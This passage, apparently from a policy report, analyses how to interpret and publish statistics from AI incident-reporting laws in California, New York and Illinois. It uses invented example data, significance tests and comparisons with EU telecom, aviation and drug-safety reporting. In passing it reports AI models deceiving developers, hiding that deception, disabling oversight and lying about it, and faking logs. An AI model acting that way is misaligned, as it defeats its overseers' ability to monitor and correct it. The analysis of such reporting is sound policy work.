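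The developers could include such a check by programming the calculation to apply the p-percent rule and return the total only if it passes. If the total were withheld, they would still learn that one developer accounted for most of the incidents or that very few developers had any.

Companies have used such methods on real data. *SCRAM* (de Castro et al., 2020) describes a pilot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which six large companies pooled encrypted data on their use of 171 security measures and their losses from 49 security incidents. The combined results included which failures had contributed to the losses, and no company had to show its own losses to the researchers or the other companies. Boston has used secure computation to compare men's and women's pay, with data from more than 100 employers in 2017, and a total over that many employers is much safer to publish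 than a total over six companies.

This method would add little for incidents that developers must report, because the regulator already has the records. It could be more useful for near misses, which developers don't have to report in California and may not want any government to have on record. Developers would first need to agree on what counts as a near miss, because nobody else could read their records and correct how they were classified. The method also can't detect lies. If A entered 1 instead of 7, the calculation would return 7 instead of 13.

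### Whether exposure would make developers less candid

Developers may tell regulators less if they expect publication to expose them. In official guidance, Britain's Government Analysis Function warns that even in surveys companies are legally required to answer, respondents who don't trust an agency with their data may be reluctant to reply or may supply poor-quality information. It gives this as a reason for caution but doesn't measure the effect.

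The usual reply is that AI developers have no choice about reporting, and EIA's experience gives this some support. Its response rates for biofuel plants are usually 100 percent, which it attributes largely to its power to require answers and to fine companies for not responding or for reporting falsely. NASS surveys some of the same industry and gets reports covering at least 90 percent of production capacity. The comparison is imperfect because NASS surveys companies, while EIA surveys individual plants. EIA was also still protecting the plants' raw-material figures at the time, so its response rate is better evidence of how well compulsion works than of how disclosure affects reporting.

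In the electricity dispute, the Department of Energy's summary of the objections mentions competitive harm and broken assurances, but no company that expected to report less. This is weak evidence that reporting would not have fallen, because companies are unlikely to threaten publicly to break the law by reporting less.

Incident reports also depend more on the reporting company's judgement than energy figures do, which weakens the comparison. A refinery knows how many barrels it produced, and EIA can compare the figure with shipments and stocks. An AI developer has to judge whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". If it decides in good faith that the deception does not, it can file nothing, and the regulator has nothing to check. A developer could therefore resolve every doubtful case in its own favour and still have a perfect compliance record.

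Fines don't remove this problem. New York can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first failure to report an incident and up to $3 million for each later one. The threshold for a large developer is $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The state would also have to prove that the incident had to be reported. In California, the risk that an employee will go to the Attorney General is probably a stronger deterrent than fines.

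Exposure is more likely to affect what developers write than whether they file. A worried company could cut its description of an incident to two vague sentences, or stop sending voluntary reports. Publishing a count by type puts little of this information at risk, because the count uses only facts that developers have to supply anyway. Publishing causes or descriptions without protection would risk much more, since developers could stop providing them.

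A regulator could look for signs of this by checking whether developers volunteer causes less often, send fewer optional reports or file fewer amendments after its policy changes. With 14 incidents a year, only a large drop would stand out from ordinary variation, so the regulator should start with the plain counts and wait at least two years before publishing anything more revealing.

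## What the published figures can tell an international assessment

Suppose the invented California scheme's yearly reports give 14 incidents one year and 22 the next. An international assessment could truthfully report that the regulator counted 57 percent more incidents. Two numbers this small can't show that frontier AI had become more dangerous, but many readers would take the increase to mean that.

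### Drawing conclusions from 14 and 22

The figure of 14 includes every incident that Cal OES counted, so it isn't a sample. It would still vary by chance from year to year even if the models, the safeguards and the amount of use stayed the same.

If nothing had changed, each of the 36 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like 36 tosses of a coin. The two-sided p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 22, in either direction. With C(36,k) as the number of ways to choose k incidents out of 36,

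p = 2 × [C(36,0) + C(36,1) + … + C(36,14)] / 2^36

= 2 × 8,348,899,448 / 68,719,476,736 = 0.24.

Chance alone would therefore produce a change this large about one time in four. To meet the conventional threshold of a p-value below 0.05, the second count would have had to be at least 28, twice the first. Even if the underlying frequency of incidents had doubled, this test would detect the change only slightly more than half the time.

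The 95 percent range for the true ratio between the two years runs from about 0.77 to 3.3, so the counts are compatible with anything from a fall of almost a quarter to a tripling. The p-value of 0.24 therefore doesn't show that nothing changed. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious as AI improves. These two reports add only weak support for that view, but they give no one who already holds it a reason to abandon it.

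The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, and some won't be. In 2026, the same outside testing company was involved in incidents at three developers. If every underlying mistake led to exactly two incidents, the comparison would be between 7 mistakes and 11, and the p-value would rise to 0.48.

Single rows contain even less information. In the invented data, weight-security incidents rose from two to three. Five incidents cannot be split more evenly between two years, so the p-value is 1.

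A count of zero is easy to overinterpret. If incidents happen independently and the expected number per year is λ, the probability of seeing none is

e^(−λ), which is 0.05 when λ = 3.

A count of zero for one year is compatible with an expected count of up to about 3 a year, at the 95 percent confidence level. Five such years in a row would lower that limit to 0.6 a year. If the regulator hears about only half of all incidents, both limits double. How much this matters depends on the type of incident. The world would probably notice an AI incident that killed more than 50 people, whatever the regulator's table showed, but a theft of model weights could stay hidden for years.

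The National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) describes fatality and fatal accident rates as the most important long-term measures of aviation safety, but fatal accidents are so rare that these rates may not give timely feedback on new equipment. Feedback would be even slower for AI, because developers may replace a model several times before a rare type of incident happens twice.

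### Why a count is not a rate

Aviation statisticians usually divide accidents by the number of departures or flight hours. California's form has no equivalent question, so its count can rise just because people use AI more. Suppose AI agents at the five developers worked 140 million hours in the first year and 440 million in the second:

14 / 140 = 0.10 incidents per million hours

22 / 440 = 0.05 incidents per million hours.

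The count rose by 57 percent while the rate halved. Growth in use on this scale is realistic. Bengio and colleagues report that ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 200 million to 700 million in a year. If incidents had grown in proportion, 14 would have become 49.

The number of ChatGPT users would be a poor measure of exposure for incidents inside a company, though. Hours of work by internal agents would be a better measure for deception, while the risk of weight theft probably depends more on how many copies of the weights exist and how many people can access them. A regulator may need a different measure for each row.

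A published count also depends on how many incidents developers notice and how many of those they report. In the invented example below, the true number of incidents doesn't change.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 50 | 50 |
| Share that developers noticed | 40% | 55% |
| Share of those that they reported | 70% | 80% |
| Published count | 14 | 22 |

The whole increase here comes from better monitoring and more complete reporting. An author who saw only the bottom row could easily present this improvement as bad news.

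Developers miss some cases, as Anthropic did when it first searched its test records for break-ins. A fall in the deception row is particularly hard to interpret, because it could mean that models deceive their developers less often or that they have become better at hiding it.

### Warnings from drug safety and aviation

The FDA, which regulates medicines in the United States, lets the public search its database of suspected side effects but warns that people can't use the reports to estimate how often side effects occur. Some reports are duplicates or lack necessary information. A report also doesn't prove that the drug caused the problem, since the patient's illness or another medicine might have.

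How often people report a drug to the FDA depends on more than the drug's safety. In an FAQ about an earlier version of the database, the FDA notes that publicity and a drug's time on the market can both affect whether people report an event. Publicity could also affect whether people report AI incidents. After the Hugging Face break-in made headlines, staff at other companies had a reason to search their logs for something similar.

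Publishing the statistics may increase the next year's count. The FDA expects its public dashboard to encourage more detailed and complete reports. If developers conclude from California's first report that their competitors are reporting borderline cases, they may report more of their own.

NASA runs a confidential, voluntary reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency doesn't verify the reports. Fewer than 20 percent of submitted reports enter the database, according to the *Business Rules* of the FAA, the US aviation regulator. A count of the database entries would therefore miss most reports. It would also miss all accidents, which go to a different agency instead.

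Changes in incentives can also affect the number of reports. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an article in an online aviation safety library, advises caution about statistical claims based only on how common a type of report is. According to the article, the spread of automatic flight-data monitoring is likely to affect how crews use NASA's system, because many monitoring programmes encourage crews to write to their airline when the data trigger an alert.

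California's figures should be better than these in some ways. Developers must report qualifying incidents, Cal OES must review the reports, and a developer can often check its logs to see whether the model caused the problem. Five developers will also file few duplicate reports, and staff can find those by hand. The warnings about missing events, publicity and the lack of a rate apply just as much to AI.

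NASA's system is useful mainly because people can read the reports. Its database includes the reporters' own descriptions of what happened, with identifying details removed, and codes that expert analysts added. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a paper on this kind of system, treats such reports as a complement to statistics and emphasises that nothing can replace knowing why a system failed or a person made a mistake. California's yearly report will probably include counts but not the reporters' descriptions.

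### A European summary of pooled reports

The EU's telecom statistics resemble what an AI regulator might publish. Telecom companies report serious incidents to national authorities, which send yearly summaries to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA publishes what it calls "anonymised and aggregated information", almost the same phrase as in California's law.

*Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) reports 188 incidents in 2024, up from 156 the year before. Even with counts this large, the p-value for the increase is about 0.09 if incidents are independent. Naydenov and colleagues warn that most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, so the data now include smaller incidents. They suggest that the peak in 2021 and 2022 may reflect the addition of internet-based services to the scheme.

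Naydenov and colleagues found that the harm, by contrast, fell from 3,906 million to 1,743 million user hours (the number of users affected by an incident multiplied by its length in hours). They concluded that telecom networks are probably becoming more resilient, but their breakdown by cause gives reason to doubt this.

| Root cause | Million user hours lost, 2023 | Million user hours lost, 2024 |
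|---|---|---|
| System failures | 3,439 | 548 |
| Human errors | 181 | 402 |
| Natural phenomena | 72 | 605 |
| Malicious actions | 214 | 184 |
| Published total | 3,906 | 1,743 |

Losses from system failures fell by more than four-fifths, but combined losses from the other three causes more than doubled, from 467 million to 1,191 million.

A more detailed cause explains nearly all of the fall. Incidents involving faulty software updates cost 2,731 million user hours in 2023 and about 520 million in 2024. Subtracting them leaves

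3,906 − 2,731 = 1,175 million in 2023

1,743 − 520 = about 1,220 million in 2024,

which is almost no change. Perhaps companies became much better at updating software, or perhaps a few enormous outages made 2023 unusual. The summary doesn't identify the companies, so readers can't check whether one of them was responsible for most of the 2023 losses.

Romania's telecom regulator, ANCOM, found a similar pattern in 2025, with more incidents but nearly 27 percent fewer users affected per incident. The total number of affected users also fell. If companies had only started reporting smaller incidents, the average would have fallen but the total would not. Readers couldn't make this kind of check if an AI regulator published only the number of incidents.

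Naydenov and colleagues' summary also contains an error that readers could catch only because it includes earlier figures. It reports 65 incidents caused by outside suppliers in 2024, but gives the 2023 figure as 52 in one place and 38 in another, so the increase is either 25 or 71 percent. Because the data set is confidential, only the agency can find out which is right.

### What a total hides

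The invented rise from 14 to 22 could have happened in very different ways. Two possibilities are below.

| Developer | First year | Second year, if only A gets worse | Second year, if everyone gets worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 15 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 14 | 22 | 22 |

The published total of 22 is the same whether only company A got worse or every company did. If only A did, a policymaker might want it inspected. If every company did, the cause might be something they share, such as a new way of training agents.

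The regulator might not even be able to publish the 22 if A was responsible for the whole increase. Subtracting the two largest contributions leaves

22 − 15 − 4 = 3,

which is 20 percent of A's 15. The total would pass the p-percent rule with p at 20 but fail with p at 25. If everyone got worse, the remainder would be 6, or 60 percent of A's 10, and the total would pass easily. A regulator that follows the rule is thus more likely to withhold a total when one developer has a serious problem. An author who treats the missing year as a random gap could miss the most worrying year in the series.

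Changes can also cancel out. If A improved from 7 incidents to 2 while B worsened from 4 to 9, the total would stay at 14. The merged row for weight security and deception could stay at 6 while thefts of weights rose from 2 to 5 and cases of deception fell from 4 to 1.

Counts by type don't show what caused the incidents. Two loss-of-control incidents might have nothing in common except their legal category, and one badly configured server might lead to both a loss of control and a theft of weights.

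Near misses are mostly absent as well. Even the EU's telecom scheme, which has a category for them, recorded just one among the 188 incidents in 2024. In an AI scheme that leaves them out, a year with no incidents and 50 near misses would look the same as a year with neither.

### Combining jurisdictions

The same incident can appear in figures from several places, so an international assessment that adds them up may count it more than once. Illinois requires a developer to file with both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary of the act by the law firm Morrison Foerster. One incident could therefore produce four state filings, two in Illinois and one each in California and New York, in addition to any notifications in Europe.

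If a developer discovers an incident on December 20, 2027, and immediately recognises that it qualifies, the deadlines can put it into different years' reports.

| Authority | Filing deadline | First yearly report that could include it if the developer files on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 4, 2028 | January 2029 |
| New York | December 23, 2027 | January 2028 |
| Illinois | December 23, 2027 | January 2029 |
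| EU AI Office | Without undue delay | No report required |

An author comparing the January 2028 reports might find the incident in New York's total but not in California's, and wrongly conclude that the two states disagreed about it.

Anonymity prevents the author from matching the duplicates, but the totals still set limits. Suppose California counts 14 incidents, New York 12 and Illinois 9. If every New York and Illinois incident is also in California's total, there were 14 events. If none of the totals overlap, there were

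14 + 12 + 9 = 35.

The number of separate events is between 14 and 35, and probably much closer to 14 because the laws cover mostly the same companies. An author who needs a single number should give the largest state total as a minimum and should not use the sum of the state totals.

The totals from California, New York and Illinois may also come to cover different developers and incidents. All three states let developers meet incident-reporting duties by following a designated federal standard, but Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois requires the federal scheme to include independent audits. If the federal government adopted a reporting standard without audits, a developer might no longer be counted in California's and New York's totals but still be counted in Illinois's. California may also widen its definition of an incident before the other states do.

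ENISA's wider collection of cyber incidents shows how a total can mislead when it combines places with different rules. Otmar Lendl, of Austria's computer emergency response team, criticises its charts in CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026). The first eight years appear to contain only telecom incidents. Reports under other laws came later, and EU countries have been putting NIS2, the newest cybersecurity law, into effect at different times. Reports probably jump in each country when the law takes effect, but the combined chart spreads those jumps over more than two years, so readers can't see how large they are.

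Lendl suggests plotting the data by months since the law took effect in each country. An AI assessment could likewise compare California's first year under its law, 2026, with New York's and Illinois's, 2027. This would separate the effect of a new law from later changes, but it would also compare older models with newer ones. With three states and few incidents, the assessment should probably show both this comparison and one by calendar year, or neither.

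The causes in the EU data changed abruptly too. System failures had been far more common than malicious actions for years, until malicious actions overtook them in 2025. ENISA didn't explain why in its charts or presentation. In Austria's data, malicious actions make up a larger share of voluntary reports than of compulsory ones, so an increase in voluntary reporting might account for some of the change. California also accepts both kinds of report, and its figures would have the same uncertainty if it didn't separate them.

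Lendl also heard from a medium-sized country that it received even fewer reports than Austria. If a small country sets a low reporting threshold, its reports can outweigh those of much larger countries in the total. He concludes that the figures are not currently "fit for decision making". He proposes publishing how reporting varies between countries without naming them, for example by giving the spread of reports per person. This works better with the EU's 27 countries than with three American states, because readers could easily guess which state was which.

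Common forms would solve part of the problem. EU countries, the European Commission and ENISA have agreed on shared templates for reports under NIS2, according to CADE's *EU cybersecurity group agrees common templates for NIS2 incident reporting*. But a shared template doesn't show which reports describe the same event. Developers would also have to put the same incident number on every filing about an event, and regulators would have to match the filings in confidence. The regulators could then publish a single count of separate events, after checking that nobody could expose a developer by subtracting the state totals from it.

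Even a perfect combined total would leave out much of the world. The five companies in the working estimate of who must report are all American, but Bengio and colleagues attribute about 24 percent of notable new models in 2024 to China. An author should describe the figure as a count of incidents reported to particular American states, not of frontier AI incidents worldwide.

### Which gaps the figures could fill

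Bengio and colleagues report that systematic data on AI-enabled fraud and sexual deepfakes are scarce, so most of the evidence came from public incident databases, including the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor. They also note that victims and institutions often don't report fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm.

California's figures will show almost nothing about how common AI scams and deepfakes are, because an ordinary scam or deepfake isn't a critical safety incident. Police records or a survey of victims would be better sources on how common AI fraud is.

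Bengio and colleagues also found that a lack of incident reporting and monitoring makes it hard to tell how well developers' current safety practices reduce risk. Pooled counts can help only a little. To judge whether a monitoring system works, a researcher would compare developers that use it with those that don't, and pooling makes that comparison impossible.

The figures could be more useful on deception. The 2026 edition relied on laboratory experiments for its examples of models disabling oversight and making false statements about it. California's definition excludes deception in evaluations designed to elicit it, so even one confirmed case in the state's report would be evidence of deception outside such tests. Some evidence of this kind is already public, including the faked logs in the OpenAI case, but a regulator's count would also cover cases that no company had announced.

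Authors should be careful with the term "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues reserve it for scenarios in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The invented California table lists eight loss-of-control incidents, but the developers may have stopped all of them within hours. Quoting that figure in a chapter on human extinction would mislead readers.

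Bengio and colleagues mention that several governments have introduced incident reporting, but consider its practical usefulness uncertain because the schemes are so new. Their edition used evidence published before December 2025. If the next edition follows a similar schedule, its cut-off will fall just before California's first report.

### Grading the possible uses

| Use | Grade | Main condition |
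|---|---|---|
| Showing that a type of event occurs | Strong | The regulator confirmed the event and published the type separately |
| Setting a minimum number of events | Good | The author allows for rounding, noise and duplicates |
| Checking public incident databases | Fair | The database and the regulator use similar definitions |
| Following a trend over several years | Weak | Definitions, coverage and detection stay fairly stable, or the regulator explains the changes |
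| Comparing developers | Not possible | None |

**Showing that a type of event occurs** requires only one genuine case, so neither under-reporting nor the lack of a rate matters. But merging rows can hide whether a type occurred at all. If the regulator publishes "6 incidents of other types", readers can't tell whether anyone stole model weights or whether all six were cases of deception. A regulator that can't publish separate counts might still be able to confirm that both types occurred.

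**A minimum** is almost as safe. If Cal OES has reviewed 14 separate incidents and counted them exactly, at least 14 incidents met the definition, and any that developers missed would only raise the number. Random rounding to a base of 5 weakens the claim, because a published 15 could mean as few as 11 incidents.

Comparing a regulator's total with a public database can reveal incidents missing from either one. If the database lists nine incidents that seem to qualify and the regulator reports five, at least four are missing from the regulator's total or don't meet its definition. If the regulator instead reports 14, at least five are missing from the database.

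The regulator could go further, because it can match individual cases. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, then seeing how many marked fish turn up in another catch. Suppose Cal OES has 14 incidents, a public database has nine, and six are in both. The estimated total is

14 × 9 / 6 = 21.

The two lists contain 14 + 9 − 6 = 17 separate incidents, so about four of the estimated 21 would be in neither. This method assumes that being in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. But dramatic incidents are probably in both lists and well-hidden ones in neither, so the true total is likely to be higher than 21.

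The same calculation would fail with incident reports filed in two states. A developer that reports an incident to California will almost certainly report it to New York too, so a nearly perfect overlap would show only that companies report the same incidents to both.

**A trend** takes years to establish. If the yearly count averaged 14 for two years and then 22 for two years, the p-value would be about 0.08. With three years at each level, it would be about 0.03. An author would therefore need six yearly reports to be reasonably confident of a 57 percent increase, and would then know only that the count had risen. Six years is a long time in AI, and the legal definition will probably have changed by then.

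Trends deserve more weight when other evidence supports them. If incident counts rise, tests show that models are better at evading monitoring, and several companies describe new failures, an international assessment can reasonably discuss an increase in risk, but it should use the count as a supporting detail.

Developers cannot be compared using the table, because the regulator designs it to prevent this. An author may be able to guess which developer had the most incidents by combining the table with companies' announcements, but a high count could come from careful monitoring or heavy use. A ranking based on these counts might penalise the most honest company.

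### Notes to request from the regulator

An author may have to approach California directly. The 2026 edition's published list of expert panel members includes nominees from the European Union but none from the United States. The request should arrive before the regulator finishes its report, because some of the answers require staff to record information during the year. The most useful notes would be:

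1. **Coverage.** How many developers had a duty to report, how many reported at least one incident, and how many confirmed that they had none? How many follow a federal standard instead? If the regulator can't safely publish all of these numbers, the first is the most important. Illinois will publish a list of the large frontier developers that file a disclosure statement with the state, which could help an author check it.
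2. **Definitions.** What legal definition did staff use, what did they count as one event, and did either change? After a change, the regulator should publish at least one year's count under both the old and the new rules, if this wouldn't expose a developer.
3. **Dates.** Does the total cover incidents that began, came to light or completed review during the year? How long did each step usually take?
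4. **Reports and events.** How many reports arrived, how many were duplicates, how many didn't qualify and how many still await review? How many were voluntary?
5. **Protection.** Did the regulator withhold, merge, round or add noise to any figures? It can keep its value of p secret and still publish the rounding base or the likely size of the error.
6. **Exposure.** How much did the use of frontier models grow? If the hours are confidential, the regulator could publish an index. In the invented example, use would rise from 100 to 314, which would be enough to show that incidents per hour had halved.
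7. **Detection.** Did developers introduce better monitoring or search old logs during the year? How many incidents came to light only because of this?
8. **Concentration.** Does the total still rise when staff leave out each developer in turn? In the example where only A gets worse, removing A leaves 7 incidents in both years, so the answer is no. The regulator would have to check whether that answer exposed A. It should also decide whether to publish the answer before it sees the data.
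9. **Overlap.** How many of the incidents did developers also report to another state or to the EU? If the regulators haven't matched their records, the report should warn readers not to add the totals together.
10. **Revisions.** Has the regulator changed any earlier figures, and why? A table with every year's current count would prevent an author from comparing a corrected number with an uncorrected one.
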